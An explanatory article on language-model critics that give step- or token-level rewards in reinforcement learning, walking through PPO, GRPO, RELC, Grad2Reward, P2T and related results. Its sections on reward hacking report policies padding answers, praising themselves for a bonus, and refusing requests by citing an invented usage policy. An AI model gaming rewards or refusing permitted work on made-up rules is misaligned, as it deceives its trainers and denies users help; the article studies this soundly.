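# Using a language model as a critic to give fine-grained feedback in reinforcement learning

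## How a language model learns from rewards and what a critic adds

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a question, some procedure scores the answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The score is usually one number for the whole answer, even when the answer runs to thousands of words. A critic is a second language model that assesses the policy's answers during training, in words or in scores. It can assess one sentence or step at a time, which gives a more detailed signal than a single number. Researchers disagree about whether the extra detail helps and what form it should take.

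### From a reward to an update

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the state. The model, called the policy, gives every possible next token a probability, and the next token is drawn according to these probabilities, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 draws. An outcome reward comes only after the last draw. It is a verifiable reward if a rule computes it, for instance by comparing the final number with a known answer or by running a program against tests. An intermediate reward is given for a token, a span, a step or a turn before the end.

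Policy-gradient methods turn these rewards into changes to the model's parameters, θ. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction to move in, an average over the $N$ tokens of a batch:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t(\theta)$$

Here $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the token it drew at position $t$, and the gradient term is the direction that makes that token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the token or the answer did than a baseline. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Raw rewards often have no negative values. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, for example, a wrong answer's raw reward never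 lowers its probability. Subtracting the average reward fixes this. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled token also makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. It divides a token's current probability by its probability when the policy sampled it, and clips this ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, the batch pushes it no further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit.

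PPO normally takes its baseline from a value function, a second network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. If the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted, the simplest estimate of a token's advantage is the change in this prediction. For example, if the predicted chance of a right answer drops from 0.7 to 0.3 when the policy writes a token, that token's advantage is −0.4. This gives each token its own signal, but it requires a second model about as large as the policy. That model is hard to train because it must be accurate at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last.

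Those costs are the reason that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, gives for replacing the value function. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question (64 in the paper's own training run) and compares each with the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

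Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. The index $t$ on the left counts tokens, and the right side does not depend on it.

Both algorithms often include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far two models differ in the probabilities they give to the same text. PPO as used on language models subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO includes it directly in the training objective. Lambert notes that many projects that train on verifiable rewards now turn the penalty off.

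### One score for every token

In a simple example of the GRPO formula, the question is 17 × 24, and a rule gives a reward of 1 for a final answer of 408 and 0 for anything else. The policy writes four answers.

| Answer | Working | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; total 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; total 398 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 17 × 20 = 320; 17 × 4 = 68; total 388 | 0 | −1 |
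| 4 | 17 × 20 = 350; 17 × 4 = 58; total 408 | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A reward of 1 therefore gives an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and a reward of 0 gives (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Answer 2 contains two correct multiplications and one wrong addition, and the update makes all three steps less likely. The update also makes the two wrong multiplications in Answer 4 more likely, because their errors cancel and the final answer is correct. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an answer deserve credit or blame for its result, and GRPO in this form does not address it. *FIPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, describes the credit as uniform across the answer, regardless of what each step contributed.

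The signal from each answer also depends on the other answers in the group. If only answer 1 had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a correct answer gets more weight when it is rarer. If all four had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) notes this limitation for questions that are much too easy or much too hard. Even when every answer is wrong, a critic could still distinguish a nearly correct answer from nonsense.

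The single score is noisy but still useful. Over many groups, "17 × 20 = 340" leads to the right total more often than "17 × 20 = 350" does, so the average update goes in the right direction. The policy must write many answers before the average settles, and it needs more of them when the answers are longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter answers. Written reasoning ranges from about 500 tokens on school problems to more than 30,000 on competition mathematics. Agents act over many turns by calling tools and reading the results, and in one software-repair setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such a run fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty. Using a rough variance argument,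 Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one.

### Two things called a critic

"Critic" has an older, different meaning in reinforcement learning. Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, together with a value function, called the critic. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this critic as "a learned measuring instrument". PPO's value function is a critic of this kind. Given an unfinished answer, it predicts the reward that the current policy will go on to receive.

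A language-model critic reads what the policy wrote and assesses it. Zhang finds no direct counterpart to this in classical reinforcement learning. The critic's assessment can differ from a value function's forecast of success. The forecast stays high after a wrong step if the policy usually recovers from it, and drops after a correct step if the policy rarely manages to finish that approach. Pan and colleagues likewise distinguish whether the steps already written are correct from the chance of eventual success.

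Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine the two meanings in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*. They train a language model to write a short summary predicting what will happen after an agent's action, and then to write a critique based on several such predictions. Like a value function, the model makes forecasts, but its output is text. They argue for text because a single number doesn't distinguish between many kinds of failure and gives a language policy little guidance on how to improve. From here on, "critic" means only the language model that assesses the policy's output, and "value function" means the network that forecasts reward.

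### What a critic sees, returns and changes

Some critics receive only the question and the policy's answer, while others also receive a reference answer or the final reward. A critic given the reference answer, 408, only has to find the error in answer 2, without first doing the calculation itself. But the extra information can also mislead. A critic told that answer 4 earned full reward could overlook its two wrong multiplications.

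A critic's output may be text, a label or a number. Pan and colleagues distinguish models with an added output layer that produces a score, models whose probability of writing a word such as "yes" serves as the score, and models that write a critique. Some critics grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A judge is a critic that gives one verdict or score for the whole answer. Other critics assess a token, a span, a step or an agent's turn. A process reward model is a critic trained to score each step. The boundaries between steps are not always obvious, and Pan and colleagues point out that splitting an answer at fixed markers such as "Step 1" can miss the places where the policy made its important decisions.

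The training code can use the critic's assessment to update the policy in several ways. It can treat step scores as intermediate rewards, from which the algorithm computes a different advantage for each part of the answer. It can instead adjust the advantages directly, or merge all the critic's findings into one reward for the whole answer. When the critique is text, as in the method of Hong and colleagues, a model can read it and rewrite the action, and the policy then learns to produce the rewritten version on its own.

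Developers can freeze the critic or keep training it. A frozen critic takes less compute and scores consistently, but the policy has the whole training run to find the critic's mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* describes periodically retraining its reward model on the policy's newest answers, mixed with 10% of older data, because a model fitted to earlier answers may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy.

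### When the score and the quality part

Whatever its form, a critic's score is a proxy reward, the score that training uses. The gold reward is the best available measure of what the trainers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the gold reward stays the same or falls. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives an example from programming, where the proxy reward is the score from the tests used in training and the gold reward is the score from a better test suite that is unavailable during training. A program that passes the training tests but fails the better ones is a hack. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) retells a much-cited example from a boat-racing game, in which the trained boat circled a small area collecting the same items over and over and never finished the race.

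Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two rewards separate. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its preferences between pairs of answers trained smaller proxy models, and PPO then trained a policy against each proxy. The gold score first rose with the proxy score and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing:

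```
reward
  |                                            proxy
  |                                      *
  |                                *
  |                          *
  |                    *     o     o
  |              *     o                 o
  |         * o                                gold
  |      *o
  |   *o
  +--------------------------------------------------
     start        distance from the starting policy
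```

The gold curve fitted the formula $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller β allows more training before the decline. A KL penalty only halted the policy earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run would have done, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

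Their proxies were scoring models that wrote no critiques. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that proxy and gold rewards also diverged when the proxy came from a language-model judge. They used GRPO to train a small policy on a proxy reward made up of a judge's rubric score and a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as an answer praising itself. The rubric score alone stood in for the gold reward. In six of eight combinations of task and feature, the proxy reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell, beginning between steps 68 and 478. The other two showed no hacking, possibly because the policy seldom produced the feature by chance and so never learned to produce it for the bonus. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, the policy scored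 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues count it as hacking when the gold reward stops rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the worse case, where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. Both experiments also used a model's score as the gold standard, so they show a policy raising one model's score at the expense of another's, which is not quite the same as measuring what people want.

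Detailed feedback increases the risk of reward hacking, because each reward added to guide learning also gives the policy something new to exploit, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out.

### Four views

Four views have formed on how to use a critic, or whether to use one at all:

- A critic should score each part of an answer, and those scores should enter training as intermediate rewards.
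- A critic should examine the parts, but what it finds should decide only a single reward for the whole answer.
- The policy should learn from the critic's words, for instance through self-distillation, in which a model learns to write without the critique what it would have written after reading it.
- A checkable final result is enough, and comparing many sampled answers can do the work that the critic was meant to do.

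## The view that a critic should score each part of an answer

Supporters of intermediate rewards want the training code to assign a reward to each part of an answer where the critic found a fault or a merit. The algorithm should then need fewer answers to learn which parts to repeat.

### RELC

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of this view. EMNLP published it that November as *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*. Its method, RELC (Rewards from Language model Critique), keeps PPO and changes only the rewards. The policy writes an answer, and a classifier or reward model scores it. The training code then sends the critic a prompt with a task description, three worked examples and the answer. The prompt can also include the final reward, which helps keep the critic's findings consistent with that score.

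In one task the policy had to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. The critic's prompt asks for the shortest words or phrases that make the text positive or negative. In one of the worked examples, "I didn't enjoy the book because the story was quite boring", the negative spans are "didn't enjoy" and "quite boring". Each token in a positive span gets a reward of +1, each token in a negative span gets −1, and the rest get 0. The code combines these with the final reward, which falls on the last token:

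$$r_t = \alpha_1 r_t^{\text{final}} + \alpha_2 r_t^{\text{critic}}$$

For the film reviews, Cao and colleagues set α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0.2. Suppose an answer has six tokens and a final reward of −2, and the critic marks tokens 2 and 3 as positive and token 5 as negative. If later rewards are not discounted, a token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
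|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's mark | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Combined reward | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Return | −1.8 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Return without a critic | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The returns now differ, but they don't match the marks. Token 1 has no mark but gains 0.2 because the praise for tokens 2 and 3 comes later. Token 4 has no mark but loses as much as the faulty token 5. Token 3 has a positive mark but gains nothing because the later penalty cancels its bonus. A single answer therefore identifies only a region of the text. Averaging over many answers narrows it down. If token 4 usually leads to something harmless, its returns in other answers offset this one, while token 5 brings the penalty every time.

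The critic's marks can decide the update even though they are much smaller than a final reward of −2. If the policy usually gets −2 on this prompt, subtracting that as a baseline leaves only the critic's marks of +0.2, +0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.2 and 0 as the training signal.

In the other two tasks, the critic is prompted to find only faults, so it can only lower the reward. In detoxification, where the policy must continue web text without toxic language, the critic lists toxic spans. In summarisation, it lists flaws, and its prompt includes the summary's score and an instruction to mark fewer segments when the score is high.

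### How well RELC worked

Cao and colleagues tried two set-ups. In one, GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, was the policy and the much stronger GPT-3.5 was the critic. In the other, Llama 2 7B was both policy and critic. The figures in the table are for GPT-2 Large unless otherwise noted.

| Measure | PPO | RELC |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 43.13% | 59.06% |
| Chance of a toxic output in 25 attempts | 4.4% | 0.7% |
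| The same, with Llama 2 as policy and critic | 12.53% | 3.68% |
| Preference score of summaries | 3.25 | 3.88 |
| Word overlap with human summaries (ROUGE-1) | 30.81 | 29.32 |

The text also stayed fluent. On the toxicity test, perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability, was 11.72 for RELC and 14.27 for PPO, compared with 11.31 for the untrained policy. In the Llama 2 detoxification runs, RELC was still ahead after counting the critic's computation.

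The sentiment test used a different classifier from the one that supplied the training reward, so the policy could not have gained merely by learning the training classifier's quirks. For toxicity, the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, provided both the training reward and the test score. The same preference model likewise scored the summaries in training and in testing. Some of the gain in the toxicity and preference scores may therefore be reward hacking. The PPO figures for GPT-2 Large on sentiment and toxicity come from earlier papers, so the learning curves are a better comparison for those tasks, because Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves. In those curves, RELC learned from fewer samples.

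Human ratings give some independent support for the summaries. Five raters assessed 200 samples and rated RELC above PPO on coverage, coherence and especially factuality. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.65 and 0.74 (1 would be perfect agreement).

The most informative experiment was a control on detoxification. Cao and colleagues gave intermediate rewards about as often as the critic did, but to randomly chosen tokens, and this did not help. More frequent rewards are therefore not enough, and the benefit depends on rewarding the right tokens. The critic and the final reward must also measure quality in similar ways. When ROUGE-1 replaced the preference score as the final reward, adding the critic's rewards did not significantly improve ROUGE-1.

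All three tasks suit the method unusually well. The film-review continuations were at most 20 tokens long and the other outputs at most 50, and a few recognisable words are often what make a text toxic or gloomy. Finding the step where a long argument goes wrong is much harder. The critic also stayed frozen, and Cao and colleagues expect critiquing to get harder as the policy improves.

### From human marks to written critiques

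RELC's critic did work that human annotators had done a year earlier in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The annotators marked the faulty spans in answers to factual questions, and the researchers trained three scoring models on the marks. One checked each part of a sentence for relevance, another checked each sentence for factual errors, and the last scored the whole answer for completeness. Marking errors took the annotators about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers.

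The specific questions were also easier to answer consistently. The completeness model agreed with the human choice between two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a model of overall preference. When annotators compared the finished policies, they preferred the one trained on detailed feedback in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on overall preferences in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The lead was modest, though the second policy had been trained on the same kind of judgement the annotators were making.

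In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built on RELC by having the critic explain its marks. They had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer and list the good and poor spans that the critique supported, then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to produce both. As in RELC, the spans become rewards of +1, −1 or 0. One argument for placing rewards on spans is that PPO often gives distant rewards less weight, for example 5% less for each token in between. At that rate, a reward at the end has only 36% of its weight for a token 20 places earlier, whereas a reward on the token itself counts in full.

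However, marking about 30% of the tokens after reasoning about the answer led to better training than marking 70%, which added noise from stylistic or irrelevant words. The trained critic also missed many faults, finding 71% of the tokens labelled negative in programs but only 22% in general question answering. Vague faults in prose are evidently harder to trace to particular words than bugs in code.

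The gains can also be small. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a single model alternates between reasoning steps and critiques of them. Adding the step critiques as rewards raised the average share of questions it answered correctly in one attempt by 1.2 percentage points. The share it solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 0.5 points.

### Adding rewards or dividing one

RELC adds the critic's rewards to the final reward, so an answer's total grows with the amount of text the critic approves. If a correct answer earns 1 and the critic adds 0.2 for every sound step, five true but pointless steps earn as much as getting the answer right. This is how a policy starts padding its answers with steps to get more reward, which is called step inflation.

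A question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that rewarding each sentence can make answers longer. Each sentence added 0.5 to the reward if it had no factual error and subtracted 0.5 if it had one. When they removed the relevance model, which had penalised unnecessary material, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large parts of its source passages. The share of sentence parts that passed the relevance check fell from 52% to 25%. The completeness reward also favoured longer answers, so the per-sentence reward was not the only cause.

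The alternative is to divide a fixed total. Wu and colleagues did this in a second task, detoxification, where a sentence's reward was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity after it. If the score runs 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 over three sentences, their rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. The second sentence stands out as the culprit, and the sum is −0.5, which depends only on the toxicity of the finished text. (The single reward for a whole text was 1 minus its toxicity, here +0.5, so the two totals differ only by a constant of 1.) A harmless extra sentence that leaves the score unchanged earns nothing. With GPT-2 Large as the policy, these sentence rewards lowered the average worst toxicity among four samples to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for one reward at the end. (RELC later reached 0.050 in the same set-up.)

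*RED* (2024) applies the same subtraction to every token, using the reward model's scores before and after that token. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead divide the reward among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each token. They show that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged.

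Dividing a single verdict among the parts of an answer preserves any error in the verdict. For example, an answer to 17 × 24 may contain two wrong multiplications and still arrive at 408. A rule that checks only the final answer gives it a reward of 1, and any division of that reward into positive shares rewards both mistakes. With RELC's weights, a critic that penalized each wrong multiplication once would reduce the total reward to 0.6. The problem with division can be worse when the verdict comes from a judge. If the judge wrongly approves an answer, a method that divides the reward according to each word's influence on the judge will give the largest share to the words that caused the error.

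### Grad2Reward

A judge's verdict is usually one word, but the computation behind it draws on the whole answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, use that computation to divide the verdict's reward. The judge reads a question, an answer and one criterion from a rubric, and writes "True" or "False". Inside the judge, each token of the answer is a vector of numbers, its embedding $e_t$. One backward pass through the judge yields the gradient $g_t$, which describes how small changes to the embedding would alter the log-probability of the verdict. The method multiplies the two and turns the results into shares:

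$$b_t = g_t^{\top} e_t, \qquad s_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}, \qquad r_t = s_t R$$

The score $b_t$ estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict, compared with an embedding of zeros. The second formula, a softmax, makes every share positive and makes the shares add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are, and $R$ is the reward for meeting the criterion. With three tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 and a reward of 1, the token rewards are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

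Training uses returns, as in RELC, so the three tokens get 1.00, 0.33 and 0.09. The algorithm compares each of these with the average over all tokens in the group's answers. If the only other answer has three tokens and received no reward, the average is about 0.24. The last token of the successful answer is below this average, so the update makes it less likely even though it belongs to the better answer. Tokens near the end of an answer have little reward left ahead of them, so this version of GRPO partly penalises tokens for their position.

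The method is also better at placing credit than blame, because it computes shares only for criteria that the judge marks as met. If a medical answer omits a required warning, that criterion contributes zero to every token. The method assigns blame to particular words only when the rubric gives negative points for something undesirable and the judge finds it in the answer.

In the main experiments, the judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and two larger models graded the results. The smallest policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 32.2 on HealthBench before training, 39.5 after GRPO with whole-answer rewards, and 44.5 after Grad2Reward. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B were 45.5, 47.8 and 51.1. Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 24 comparisons across three policies, four benchmarks and two graders. It beat RuscaRL, a stronger method that also uses the rubric to guide what the policy tries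 during training, in 20 of 24. It matched GRPO's best results on HealthBench and another medical benchmark in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer steps.

Using a larger judge, with 30 billion parameters, raised the small policy's HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9. How the reward was divided mattered more. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions that used only the size of each gradient, not its direction. These scored 38.7 and 38.0 on HealthBench, slightly below ordinary GRPO, which doesn't divide the reward. The paper's table doesn't show this, because its GRPO row repeats the scores of the untrained model.

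Zhang and colleagues also adapted the method to mathematics. On five of six benchmarks, it matched or beat all three methods that train process reward models. This version adds the full outcome score to the last token on top of the divided rewards.

### Rubrics to Tokens

Grad2Reward uses the same judge to reach a verdict and to locate the part of the answer it applies to, whereas *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) separates the two tasks. It trains policies to follow instructions with several constraints, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. Code checks the constraints it can verify, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 judges the rest. Another model, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, estimates how relevant each token is to each constraint. It learned this from answers in which a strong language model had marked the relevant text. Some of those answers were minimal rewrites that broke a constraint,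 included so that the smaller model would learn to spot small differences.

A token's reward for a constraint is its relevance, with a plus sign if the answer meets the constraint and a minus sign if it doesn't. The method subtracts the answer's average token reward, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the results over the constraints. The policy then learns from a sum of two advantages:

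$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,A_{i,t}^{\text{token}}$$

The answer-level part is the usual GRPO advantage. Suppose it is −1 for a five-token answer with a forbidden word at token 4, and the relevance is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. The token rewards are 0, 0, 0, −1 and 0, which normalize to +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −2 and +0.5. Adding these to the answer-level advantage with a weight of 0.5 gives the forbidden word an advantage of −2 and the other tokens −0.75. The average is still −1, because the token-level part only redistributes advantage within the answer. Extra text therefore brings no gain by itself, which is also true when the answer's advantage is divided among its tokens. Unlike division, this method can give some tokens a positive advantage and others a negative one.

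Normalising within each answer prevents long answers from dominating the average, as they would if the tokens of all the answers were pooled. Qwen3-4B scored 85.21 on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, with this method and 82.99 with pooling. But normalising also discards information about how confident the relevance model was. A relevance of 0.05 on one token and 0 on the others produces the same advantages as 1 and 0. When only one token is marked, the size of its advantage also grows with the length of the answer. It was −2 in the five-token example and would be −10 with 101 tokens.

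Ordinary GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward for meeting every constraint scored 82.99 on IFEval, and adding token-level rewards raised this to 85.21. On IFBench, a harder benchmark, the score rose from 32.99 to 34.69. Averaged over models and benchmarks, token-level rewards increased fully correct answers by 2.5 points over the strongest comparable training without them. The relevance model added 8.5% to the computing time. It also seems to have made training steadier. When the reward was the share of constraints met, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B dropped sharply during ordinary GRPO training, but not with the token-level version.

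*Rubrics to Tokens* includes a control much like RELC's, using random relevance scores. These lowered the IFEval score to 70.43, compared with 83.40 for the untrained model, whereas random rewards in RELC only failed to help. The normalisation probably explains part of the difference, since it gives random scores as much weight as informative ones.

### P2T

A process reward model scores each step, but a step can contain hundreds of tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the step's score among its tokens. Its method, P2T (Process-to-Token), estimates how much replacing a given token with a padding token, which carries almost no meaning, would change the step's score. Testing each replacement separately would require one run of the process reward model per token, so P2T uses a gradient to approximate all the changes in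 one forward and one backward pass, much as Grad2Reward does.

P2T takes the size of each estimated change, ignores its sign, and converts the sizes into shares $w_t$ that sum to 1 within the step. With a step score $R_s$, the token's reward is

$$r_t = R_s + 0.5\,w_t R_s$$

If a step scores 0.8 and its four tokens have shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, their rewards are 1.00, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.84. Every token gets the full step score plus a bonus that depends on its share. P2T includes the full score to limit the damage from errors in the gradient estimate. It adds the result to the token's GRPO advantage without subtracting a baseline, so an additional step with a positive score raises the advantages of all its tokens. This leaves P2T open to the padding problem that a pure division avoids.

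Because the method ignores the sign of a phrase's influence and counts only its size, even a phrase that lowered a good step's score can earn one of the step's largest bonuses. Wu, Tan and colleagues tested a version that kept the sign, and it averaged 52.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.8 for the version that ignored it. They suggest that positive and negative influences within a step are usually unbalanced, and they leave a better use of the sign to later work.

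Those averages come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 27.3 before training and 48.0 after GRPO with only an outcome reward. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, P2T scored 40.3, compared with 28.8 for GRPO. It improved on GRPO in all 40 combinations of model setting and benchmark, including five that combine images with text. In a run with a smaller model, it reached GRPO's best accuracy in a quarter to a third of the steps.

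GRPO had no process reward model to learn from in these comparisons, so part of P2T's gain could come from the extra model's knowledge. An ablation separated this effect from that of dividing each step's score among its tokens. Giving every token its step's undivided score raised the average from 48.0 to 50.6, and P2T's division raised it to 53.8. More than half of the improvement therefore came from distinguishing the tokens within a step.

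The quality of the scores mattered about as much. Wu, Tan and colleagues ran P2T with three process reward models and got averages of 53.8, 52.4 and 50.0. The full method with the weakest model did slightly worse than using the strongest model's step scores undivided.

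## The view that a critic should examine the parts but reward only the whole

Supporters of a single reward want to keep the detailed examination but remove the incentive to add steps just to collect more reward. Their critic assesses an answer part by part, in writing, and then gives one score, which PPO or GRPO treats like any other outcome reward. Extra steps increase the reward only if they lead the critic to give the whole answer a higher score.

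A single score is also less sensitive to some of the critic's mistakes. If the critic wrongly faults one sound step in a long answer, step rewards penalise that step, while the overall verdict may still be right. If the policy makes an error and corrects it two lines later, the critic can take the correction into account before it scores. A single score also removes the need to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

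### What a written critique adds

Supporters also argue that writing a critique makes the verdict more accurate. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a school mathematics problem in which two services that normally cost $10 each are sold as a bundle at 20% off. The answer under review overlooked the word "each" and charged $8 for the bundle instead of $16. A conventional scoring model rated the answer's correctness at 0.999 out of 1. A critic that first recalculated each step found the error and gave the answer 0.0015. On a full test of such problems, using the critic to choose among several answers raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%.

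Choosing among finished answers is easier for a critic than training a policy, because the policy can adapt to the critic. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges in reinforcement learning. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the gold reward and the grades used to train smaller judges. Some of these judges reasoned in writing before grading, and others graded immediately. On a fixed test set, the two groups agreed with the large model about equally well. But when policies were trained against judges that graded immediately, the proxy reward from those judges rose while the gold reward fell. Policies trained against judges that reasoned reached high gold rewards, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned trained a better policy by this measure than a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't. The non-reasoning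 judges still did worse when given rubrics written by the large model.

But the successful policies had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. The large model accepted this too. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning brought the small judges closer to the large one, but gives little evidence about whether the answers improved. Reasoning also took a lot of compute, since the judges occupied as many GPUs as the policy's own training.

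### Reading a number from text

The simplest method is to have the critic end with a grade and copy that grade from its text. This discards how likely the critic was to write other grades. Suppose the critic gives one answer a "7" with probability 0.6 and an "8" with probability 0.4, and gives another answer a "7" with probability 0.6 and a "4" with probability 0.4. The most likely grade is 7 for both answers, but the expected grades, weighted by probability, are 7.4 and 5.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the expected grade for this reason, and Liu and colleagues used it as their reward, on a scale from 0 to 9.

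Ties are a particular problem in GRPO, because a group of equal scores gives the policy no learning signal. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how often ties occur on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. On a nine-point scale, the most likely grade was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with Llama 3.1 8B. In those tied pairs, the expected grade (the average of the possible grades, weighted by the judge's probabilities) was higher for the better answer about 70% of the time. Overall, using the expected grade was more accurate than using the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons.

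If the critic's verdict is "Yes" or "No", its probability of writing "Yes" can serve as the score. Zhang and colleagues sample $K$ critiques of the same answer and average this probability:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_i)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $v_i$ the $i$-th critique. Three critiques that lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a score of 0.6. The usual number of critiques was 32.

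Writing a single explanation before grading can make a judge less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that judges were more accurate without a written explanation in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, accuracy was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without. The explanation committed the judge to one line of reasoning, and the judge then put nearly all its probability on one grade. Most of these judges were general-purpose models that wrote one brief explanation, whereas Zhang, Liu and their colleagues trained their critics to reason about answers. Writing an explanation before grading seems to help when the critic is good at it.

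### Critic-RM

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic on its own critiques, without a stronger model as a teacher. The method, Critic-RM, starts from Llama 3.1 70B and a set of pairs of answers in which the preferred one is known.

1. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a grade from 1 to 10.
2. The code keeps a pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average grade.
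3. The model then refines the critiques. In one version it grades them and keeps the best two, and in the other it writes summaries that combine the ten.
4. Training teaches the model to write the refined critiques and to score an answer after reading its critique.

The last step minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L=\lambda\,\ell_{\text{critique}}+(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{score}},\qquad \ell_{\text{score}}=-\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-})$$

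The critique loss is low when the model gives the refined critiques a high probability. The score loss is low when the preferred answer's score, $r^{+}$, is well above the other answer's score, $r^{-}$ (σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability). The weight λ is 1 during the first pass through the data and falls from 1 to 0.1 during the second, because critique writing benefits from repeated training, while models that learn scores tend to overfit after one pass. The finished model writes a critique, and an added output layer takes the answer and the critique and returns a number.

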